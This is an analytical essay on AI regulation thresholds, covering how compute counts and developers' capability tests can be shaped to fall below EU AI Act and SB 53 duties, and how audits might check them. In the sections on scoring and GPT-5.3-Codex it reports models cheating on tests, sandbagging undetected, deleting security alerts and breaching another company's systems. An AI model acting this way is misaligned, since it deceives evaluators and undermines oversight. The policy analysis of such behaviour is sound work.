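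A company can lower its compute count by classifying rejected samples as failed experiments, and the two can be hard to tell apart. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best. If it tries out a way of generating data and discards the results as a failure, it counts none of them. But a company that generates ten equal batches with slightly different instructions and trains on the best two could call the other eight failed experiments, leaving out 80% of the compute used to generate the data. Those eight are better described as rejected samples if the company made the ten batches in order to choose among them, but only its internal documents would show that.

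A merged model's compute count depends on how many times the shared pre-training is counted. Suppose a company fine-tunes one model in two different ways and then averages the parameters of the two versions. Pre-training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and each round of fine-tuning took 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP if the pre-training counts once and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP if it counts twice. Counting it once makes more sense, since the company performed those operations only once, but the guidelines do not address this case.

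### One model under three rules

Suppose a company trains a student model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The usual approximation for training compute gives 6 × 50 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

One trillion of the tokens are synthetic. The company generated them with a parent model that has 500 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. To get a trillion good tokens, it generated five trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all five trillion took about 2 × 500 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

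| Counting rule | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's rule, if the synthetic data is private | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The Commission's rule, if the synthetic data is public | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| A rule that also adds the parent's training | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The student is equally capable in all three cases. If the company forgot to count the discarded tokens, it would report 7 × 10^24, so in this example whether the model passes the threshold depends only on the rule for discarded samples.

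The company could also get below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. This is a good reason to exempt a company that unknowingly collects AI-written web pages, but the wording also covers a company that generated the data itself, for which the reason is a poor one. Publishing would let competitors use the data, so this option is probably unattractive when the data is valuable. It is unclear whether the four trillion discarded tokens would drop out of the count along with the published ones.

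A company that buys synthetic data may not know how much the seller discarded. If the seller used the same 500-billion-parameter model and kept half of what it generated, a trillion purchased tokens took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to produce. If it kept only a tenth, they took 10^25. The student's total would be 8 × 10^24 or 1.6 × 10^25 respectively, a far wider range than the 30% margin. In its April 2025 draft of the guidelines, the Commission's AI Office proposed letting providers use reasonable estimates when they did not know the rejection rate (*Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope*, 2025).

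Some companies wanted the computation used to generate synthetic data excluded from the count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry comment on the draft, argues that only part of a synthetic dataset usually ends up in the final training data, and that isolating the computation used to generate that part is technically infeasible. The Commission's final rule largely avoids this problem, because a provider that counts everything it generated does not have to separate out the part it used. The objection is stronger when one dataset is used to train several models, because the guidelines do not explain how to divide the computation among them.

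### The gap for distilled models

At least one law firm has misstated the rule on distillation. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the compute count for a distilled version of a large model must take into account the computation used to create the original. But the Commission's list expressly exempts the training of parent models. A company only has to count the computation used to generate the parent's answers, and only if those answers are private.

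DLA Piper may still be right about some compressed models, for a different reason. The European Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one pre-training run as the same model. A company that only stores its model's parameters with fewer digits has therefore probably not made a new model, and the smaller version stays in the same legal class as the original. A student model trained in its own run on 20 trillion tokens looks much more like a new model with its own count. It is less clear how to treat a student that the company made from its own parent model in a short run.

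Under the guidelines, the company in the example adds nothing for the parent's training because it trained the student on the parent's answers. If it had started the student from some of the parent's parameters, it would have had to add the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train them. The Commission does not explain why using answers is exempt, but one practical reason is that the parent often belongs to another company, which may keep its compute count secret.

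*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a company could train a parent model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only student models that were trained on its answers and fall below the threshold. The EU's AI Act might still cover the parent, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A regulator could argue that a parent whose answers trained a commercial product is essential to that product. The company could reply that the parent was a development tool, and the Act does not cover models used only for research or development before they reach the market.

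One of the two remedies Pistillo and Villalobos propose is to apply the duties to every student model whose parent model is above the threshold. This would be simple, but it would also cover very small models. Their examples include Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that six people developed using OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT as parents. A team of that size could hardly carry out duties meant for the largest developers.

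The other remedy is to lower the threshold for students by the factor that distillation saves, which they put at up to ten. In the EU this would mean a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for students. But the evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed. Some of their examples compare model sizes rather than computation, and a smaller student is not necessarily as capable as its parent. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. If that is typical, a threshold of 10^24 would cover students no more capable than an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the level at which the EU's duties begin.

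### When another company continues the training

Under the European Commission's limit, a company that retrains someone else's model takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation, so a fixed limit would bring duties sooner for modifying a large model than for modifying a small one in the same way.

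In its draft, the AI Office had proposed a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for modifying a systemic-risk model. For other models, it had proposed adding the modifier's compute to the original model's. If the sum was above 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew or should have known the original figure, the modifier would have owed the full safety duties.

The final guidelines do not include that test for modifiers. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company modifies it with another 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. Under the draft, the second company would have had to assess and reduce the model's risks. Under the final guidelines, it normally has no duties as a provider because it used 22% of the original compute. The first company's own model is still below the threshold, so probably nobody has the safety duties for the modified one. If the first company had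 done the extra training itself, or someone else had done it on its behalf, the total would have counted and the first company would have had to notify the Commission.

The industry comment had asked for the sum to be removed. It argued that a small company could become responsible for a systemic-risk model by making a trivial change to a model just below the threshold, and that companies might avoid minor safety improvements for the same reason. Both points are fair for very small changes, but a minimum size for modifications would have addressed them without exempting a change of 22%.

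Several companies could also modify a model in turn. If another company added a further 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the model in the example, the total would reach 1.3 × 10^25, although neither modifier had come close to using one-third of the original compute. The guidelines do not cover such a sequence. For President Biden's 2023 executive order, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed adding together the compute from successive modifications and setting the limit at 15% of the original compute instead of one-third.

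They derive the 15% from experiments on how a language model improves with more training. Its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They estimate that a 2% reduction in loss is the smallest researchers could reliably distinguish from chance. A reduction of that size takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%. By the same formula, a third more compute reduces the loss by about 4%, so the Commission's limit allows roughly twice as large an improvement.

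But the formula describes general training, and a modifier can choose data that teaches a particular skill. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a model's results on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. DLA Piper has seen institutions change a model's abilities substantially with far less than a third of the original compute. Under the guidelines, the one-third figure is only an indication of whether the model's generality, abilities or risk changed significantly. A modifier that stays below a third but makes a model much better at, say, finding security flaws may therefore still owe duties.

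### Operations performed and operations saved

The Commission mostly counts operations that took place. Pistillo and Villalobos also want to include operations that a developer avoided. They draw on the idea of *adjusted compute*, the amount of compute the developer would have needed to reach the same performance without help from an earlier model.

The two approaches give different results for *model expansion*, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and trains the larger one. Studies that Pistillo and Villalobos cite found compute savings of 20% to 76%. If training a model from scratch would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and expansion saves half, the developer performs 7.5 × 10^24 operations, including those for the smaller model. Under the Commission's rule, the developer reports that number and stays below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for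 expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 if regulators want to be cautious, so the duties would apply to this model.

A developer can also move computation from training to *inference*, the use of the finished model to answer questions. For example, the model can write many answers to the same question and pick the best. In one mathematics test, making ten times as many attempts improved results about as much as using five times the training compute. More generally, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, the benefit continues beyond that range.

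One proposal would convert the extra computation a model uses to produce each answer into training compute and add it to the count. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the usual amount for each answer would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. (The proposal's example describes an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as three factors of ten, but it is four.) This would be difficult to apply because a developer can change the amount of computation per answer at any time and may let customers choose it. The same model could then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

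| Question | AI Office's draft | European Commission's final guidelines | Pistillo and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's training in distillation | Not mentioned | Left out | Cover all students of large parents, or lower the threshold up to tenfold |
| Retraining by another company | Duties above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model; for others, if the sum passes 10^25 | Duties above a third of the original compute | Counts above 15% of the original compute |
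| Expanding an older model | Add the older model's training | Add the older model's training | Also lower the threshold |
| Extra computation per answer | Left out | Not mentioned | Convert and add |

Adjusted compute is closer to what lawmakers worry about, since equally capable models would count the same however developers built them. But it is much harder to check, because the compute a developer would have needed without distillation or expansion is hypothetical, whereas the developer has records of what its chips did. The developer would have to estimate the hypothetical amount, probably from its own unpublished experiments, and could choose the assumptions that gave the lowest result. The Commission's approach is therefore safer for self-reported counts, even though it misses more of the capable models.

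### Six million dollars for DeepSeek-V3

Narrow accounting can mislead people even when the developer explains what it has left out. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its model DeepSeek-V3 had cost $5.576 million, and many commentators took this for the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek had calculated the figure from 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated in its technical report that it covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments. The company also did not claim that the figure covered its staff or the purchase of its chips.

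The omitted research would make little difference to DeepSeek's count under the EU rules, because the Commission leaves out most research too. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the shortcut (6 × active parameters × tokens) gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold. DeepSeek also trained it on answers from its R1 series of reasoning models. If those answers were private, the compute used to generate them would count, but it would have to be about twice that of the main training run for the total to reach the threshold.

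The boundary between the final training run and experiments would matter more under a law with a spending threshold, such as the 100 million dollars in New York's original bill. A company that spent 60 million dollars on its final training run and 60 million on experiments would exceed that threshold only if the experiments counted.

### Efficiency or evasion

Developers have good reasons to reduce training compute even where no legal duty depends on it. Chips and electricity are expensive, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Many techniques for doing this also predate the laws. Researchers described distillation in 2015 and used trained models to speed up the training of new ones in 2018, years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Some of the best-known distilled models were far too small to approach any legal threshold.

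A low count is therefore weak evidence that a developer is trying to avoid the law. It helps to ask whether a choice would make sense without the threshold. Distilling a model would, because the student costs less to run. Moving computation from training to inference makes every answer more expensive, so it often makes little sense otherwise, and Pistillo and Villalobos doubt for this reason that many developers would do it to stay below a threshold. Relabelling rejected data as a failed experiment changes only the count. A company that ends a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP may have run out of money or useful data. Even if it stopped because of the law, it limited its compute rather than misreporting it.

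Developers can fairly defend a low compute count by pointing to efficient training, but efficiency also makes a compute threshold a worse guide to danger. A model honestly built with 6 × 10^24 FLOP is no less dangerous than if it had taken the 3 × 10^25 once needed. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the researcher Sara Hooker, who objects that compute thresholds ignore many techniques that dramatically improve performance, because these techniques add nothing to training compute. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that the threshold encourages providers to optimise their models to fall below it without necessarily making them safer.

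In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose using compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then help determine which safeguards a model needs, and regulators would update the threshold as the technology changed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, similarly treats compute in its *Issue Brief* as a useful stand-in until better measures of ability are ready. This approach is reasonable for models above the threshold, where a count that is too high leads only to an unnecessary check. It helps less with an efficient model below the threshold, which may never get a closer look.

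Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do but do not name any that has misreported its compute to avoid a law. Such misreporting would be hard to prove, because an investigator would need the company's own records and would have to show that the company broke a clear rule. For several of the choices that lower a count, such as publishing one's own synthetic data, the company could answer that it followed the guidelines as written.

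## Capability thresholds judged by the developer's own tests

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so it can cover a capable model that was trained with little computation, but ability is harder to measure than computation. A test result depends on which tasks the testers choose, how much help they give the model and what they accept as a success. The developer usually makes these choices and then reports the result.

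OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for model capabilities that could cause severe harm in each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may release a model above High only with sufficient safeguards, and a model above Critical needs safeguards even during development. Policies like this were once purely voluntary, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*), so a company's own test result can trigger a legal duty.

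### From a test to a duty

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a programming model released in February 2026, shows how many decisions lie between a test and a duty:

| Step | What OpenAI did for cyber attack | What it could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tasks | Used three sets of hacking tests, including 15 simulated network attacks | Added networks with active defenders |
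| Bring out the model's best performance | Let the model summarise its earlier work and carry on | Given it less time or fewer tools |
| Score the results | Passed the model on a simulated attack if one of 16 attempts succeeded | Required most attempts to succeed |
| Compare with the written threshold | Required a pass on all three sets | Required a pass on any one |
| Decide | Treated the model as High without being certain | Waited for stronger evidence |

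The tasks were easier than real attacks in some ways. OpenAI acknowledges that its simulated networks had no defenders to notice and stop an intruder, and fewer distractions than a real network. It therefore considers good results on all three sets necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. This leaves room to argue that a model with excellent results is still below the threshold.

Allowing 16 attempts makes a pass much more likely. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9^16) of succeeding at least once in 16. Allowing that many attempts makes sense if a criminal can keep trying, but less sense if the first failure would alert the victim.

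The written threshold describes capabilities without giving a number. A model can reach High, for example, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI has to turn such phrases into pass marks, which can separate models that are almost equal. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because its operations were not consistent enough. On OpenAI's consistency test, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts and could easily be chance. If the pass mark lay between the two scores, those three successes were enough to change the result on this test. The new model was more clearly ahead in the simulated attacks, where it passed 12 of 15 and its predecessor passed 8.

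OpenAI also makes the final decision internally. A group of its leaders reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

### Scoring cheating and refusals

The scoring rule alone can greatly change a result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate the model's *50% time horizon* (METR, 2026). This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

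GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its final answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
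|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under a law that imposed duties on models with a time horizon above 50 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol was covered would depend on how METR scored cheating. The model would be below the threshold if METR counted cheating as failure, but above it if METR excluded the cheating or counted it as success. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all the estimates come from the same test runs.

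None of these ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats has not shown it can do the task, but it might have done it honestly if cheating had been impossible. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as success would be odd in a test of ordinary programming, but less so in a test of hacking, where finding a way around the rules is close to the ability being tested.

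METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Even this outside assessment therefore relied partly on the developer's own figures.

OpenAI had to make a similar decision about whether to count one of GPT-5.3-Codex's simulated attacks. The model set off too many alarms to complete the task, but then found a key in a log, used it to enter the alarm system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had left the key there by accident, and when it removed the key, the model failed. OpenAI did not count the first result, which would have raised the model's score from 12 to 13 out of 15. This kept the test to the skill it was meant to measure, but real companies also leave keys in logs, and OpenAI itself calls the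 behaviour realistic.

Refusals raise the same problem, because a model that declines to answer a question about viruses may know the answer. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. A model with that refusal rate that answered 50 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly would score 50% if refusals counted as failures, 71% if the testers left them out and 80% if they counted as successes. OpenAI says it counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, to avoid underestimating the model. This is the cautious choice, but a developer that wanted a low rating could count refusals as failures and describe its method just as openly.

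A model may also deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected in adversarial trials.

### One model, two test set-ups

Testers connect a model to its tasks with software called a *harness*, which passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The harness can matter more than the model's settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results of testing Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules, and the score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people.

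ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it grows too long, using features that OpenAI designed for the model. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model works on a problem before acting:

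| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A developer could truthfully report anything from 17.5% to 99.9% for the same model. Requiring the developer to use the Provider Adapter narrows that range from 82 percentage points to less than four, so a rule that specified the harness would remove most of the developer's choice over what to report.

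The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes comparisons between companies fair. The Provider Adapter harness instead shows what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for testing models with their makers' tools. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. The model lost its reasoning after every move and, in long games, its record of the earliest moves. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise its history, as its products do, the score rose to 38.3%.

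OpenAI's argument for testing a model with its memory switched on is a good one for safety thresholds. People who want to misuse the model will use it with memory on, so a test without memory understates what the model can do for them. The argument also applies when the developer would prefer a low score. A company that advertises a result from its own harness should not be able to rely on a lower one from a plainer harness when a regulator asks.

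No legal duty depends on ARC-AGI-3 scores, and OpenAI had good reason to want a high one. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

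### Why a developer may choose the higher rating

Developers sometimes use their discretion to treat a model as having reached a threshold when the evidence is inconclusive. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber attack, although the company had no definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. OpenAI could have cited evidence for a lower rating. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the tasks in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The model also did slightly worse than its predecessors at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

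On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. One way to reach the threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the rating might have argued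 that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems.

OpenAI says it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. Leaving out necessary safeguards could help someone carry out a serious attack, which is worse than inconveniencing customers with unnecessary ones. A company may also fear being sued or fined after such an attack if it had rated the model lower, because that decision would look careless.

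A high rating can also be good advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), which sounds more certain than the system card. OpenAI presented Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench as evidence of danger in its safety announcement and as an achievement in its launch announcement.

These ratings are weak evidence of how developers would behave if a higher rating brought an expensive legal duty. In the formula for when a false report benefits a developer, the gain depends on K, the cost of the duty. OpenAI had already spent months preparing the safeguards against misuse when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so accepting the rating added little to its costs.

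Astra is a better test because the rating could have been much more expensive. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It delayed parts of Astra's development and held back a large training run until 28 August. These delays must have been costly. But OpenAI also decided which safeguards were adequate, and it released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. Agents in one of its cyber tests had also recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and some of the pauses were a response to that incident. If a regulator set the safeguards and decided when they were good enough, a Critical rating could cost far more, and OpenAI would have a stronger reason to question whether two systems are "many".

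### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute about which duties it triggered. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without some of the safeguards its own framework required. According to Nolan, the dispute could become the first test of the law and lead to millions of dollars in fines.

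The missing safeguards concerned *misalignment*, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. For example, a model that is good at hacking might disable the systems that monitor it. For a model rated High in cyber attack, the framework's list of safeguards includes protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally.

OpenAI replied that this protection is needed only if the model also has *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyber attack, without human direction. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did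 not look ambiguous to him.

The framework's text gives OpenAI some support, but the Midas Project's reading is more natural. One table lists the risks beside the required safeguards. The risk description mentions long-range autonomy, which suggests that OpenAI had in mind models that combine it with High capability, but the safeguard itself has no such condition. A separate table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any area. That entry appears under long-range autonomy, so it could apply to every High model or only to those that also have this ability.

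Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The system card also reports some evidence that the model had this ability. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and a US government testing centre observed the model making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Neither observation proves that the model could complete a serious attack without direction. But OpenAI treated the lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguard, even though it had accepted the stricter rating for cyber attack because it could not rule out that the model had that ability.

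The two decisions also differed in how much caution would have burdened OpenAI. The company was cautious about misuse, where its safeguards were ready and caution was easy. For misalignment, OpenAI writes that its internal monitoring reviewed the model's actions only afterwards and would not have been adequate for the kind of safeguards report that the stricter reading required. Adopting that reading might have delayed the model, and the company chose the favourable one. This fits the formula, though a single case can't show that the burden was the reason, and OpenAI may have sincerely read its own policy that way.

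OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, so this is better described as a disputed reading than as a misreport. But it gave that interpretation only after it knew the test results. California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, declined to say whether there was an investigation.

### Rewriting the thresholds

A developer that writes its own thresholds can also change them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk, from low to critical, and allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels, and it replaced the score after safeguards with a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

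In the 2025 version, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. It split the earlier model autonomy category into several parts. Self-improvement kept formal thresholds, but OpenAI made long-range autonomy a subject for further research because it considered its understanding of the risk too immature. Resolving the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex ten months later depended on an ability for which OpenAI had no established threshold.

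Companies sometimes have to revise their rules, because models become too capable for existing tests and because they learn which dangers are realistic. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. A change is more suspect if it relaxes a rule just before or after a particular model would have broken it. OpenAI is very unlikely to have written the 2025 revision to help GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out much later. But it issued the February 2026 clarification alongside that model, which benefited from it.

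SB 53 discourages companies from ignoring their policies but lets them promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires a company to do little more than adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its duties under California and EU law, and said the Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond the law. If California treats only the new document as binding, OpenAI could break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without breaking SB 53. The new document does cover harmful manipulation, probably because the EU's code of practice for these models includes it. A company has less freedom to drop a risk that a law or an official code lists.

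### Arguing that a large model is not among the most capable

In the EU, a provider can escape the duties that its compute count triggers by presenting evidence about its model's capabilities. If training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the provider may argue in its notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning that it does not match the most advanced models, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Under Article 52, the provider must substantiate its arguments, and the European Commission decides whether they are sufficient.

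If the European Commission accepts a provider's arguments against the extra duties, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the arguments, it treats the duties as having applied since the model met the compute threshold, according to the Commission's published answers on the guidelines. A provider therefore cannot delay the duties by making a weak argument, unlike the French firms that seem to have used a false headcount to postpone a works council.

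Here a provider has an incentive to make its model look weak, unlike in a launch announcement. Because the test is relative, the provider can do this by choosing a harness that lowers its own model's score or by comparing that score with a rival's best result. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra would score 36 percentage points lower on the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter. The comparison would mean little unless the Commission knew the harness, the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals for both models.

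A provider may have to notify the Commission before it has trained the model. It then has nothing to test, so it has to base any argument about the model's ability on a forecast, perhaps from smaller models. It also has to forecast what rivals will release, since a model can fall behind the most advanced ones because other companies release better models. Article 52 provides for later reassessment only of models that the Commission itself has designated, so a provider above the compute threshold has good reason to make its case at the start, when the evidence is weakest.

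The provider still supplies most of the evidence, but unlike OpenAI under its own framework, it does not make the final decision.

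## Checks, penalties and rule design

The Commission can judge a provider's arguments well only if it can check the evidence behind them, which is still hard for compute counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers report.

### A second measure of the same thing

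Second figures collected for other purposes, such as those in the payroll declaration, the census or the household survey, revealed the false counts in France, Spain and Colombia. A second figure works best as a check if falsifying it brings no gain or carries its own penalty, as with the French payroll declaration.

Comparing a reported figure with a second one exposes large lies better than small ones, because the two seldom measure exactly the same thing. If a data centre's electricity use implied about 3 × 10^25 operations, a report of 8 × 10^24 would need a good explanation. But the electricity data could not show whether the true number was 9.5 × 10^24 or 1.05 × 10^25, or how many of the operations were safety tests, which the EU's rules exclude. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for rough detection of large computing sites. By itself, it cannot distinguish AI training from other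 work such as climate simulation, and no published study has measured how often it would raise a false alarm.

Looking for bunching just below a threshold doesn't require a second figure to check each report against, but it is of little help with AI because there are too few developers. Suppose that, without any threshold, an average of three models a year would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Six or more would fall there by chance about one year in twelve, so a doubling would be weak evidence of bunching. In a size band where economists expect 200 firms, the number would practically never double by chance.

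The Commission would not see such a cluster anyway, because providers below the threshold do not have to notify it. Outsiders could estimate the missing numbers, but someone who has to guess how fully the chips were used can easily be wrong by 20%, the width of the whole band.

### Random audits

An authority that audits only suspicious reports will miss false counts that look ordinary. Random audits can select any report, so reporting a plausible number doesn't rule out an audit.

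The detection rate p in the formula for false reports is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the lie. If an authority audits 40% of reporters and its auditors find half of the lies among them, p is 20%. The authority can raise p by auditing more reporters or by giving its auditors better access to records.

There are so few AI developers that the Commission could in principle examine every model near the threshold instead of choosing some at random. To find those models, it would first have to list the companies with enough chips to reach 10^25 FLOP, including those that have reported nothing.

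### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside auditor adds little if the company can choose a lenient one. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat needed a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times, measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the regulator. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant hired its own auditor and negotiated the price. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a full audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors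 presumably skipped some measurements.

The economists studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Technicians from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
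- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the technicians also repeated readings at some of the other 240 plants, where the auditors did not expect it. These checks showed that about 29% of audits under the old system falsely put a reading below the legal limit. According to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust in the air), when 59% did. The auditors placed nearly three quarters of plants just below the limit, where the technicians found only 19%.

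Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for them. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

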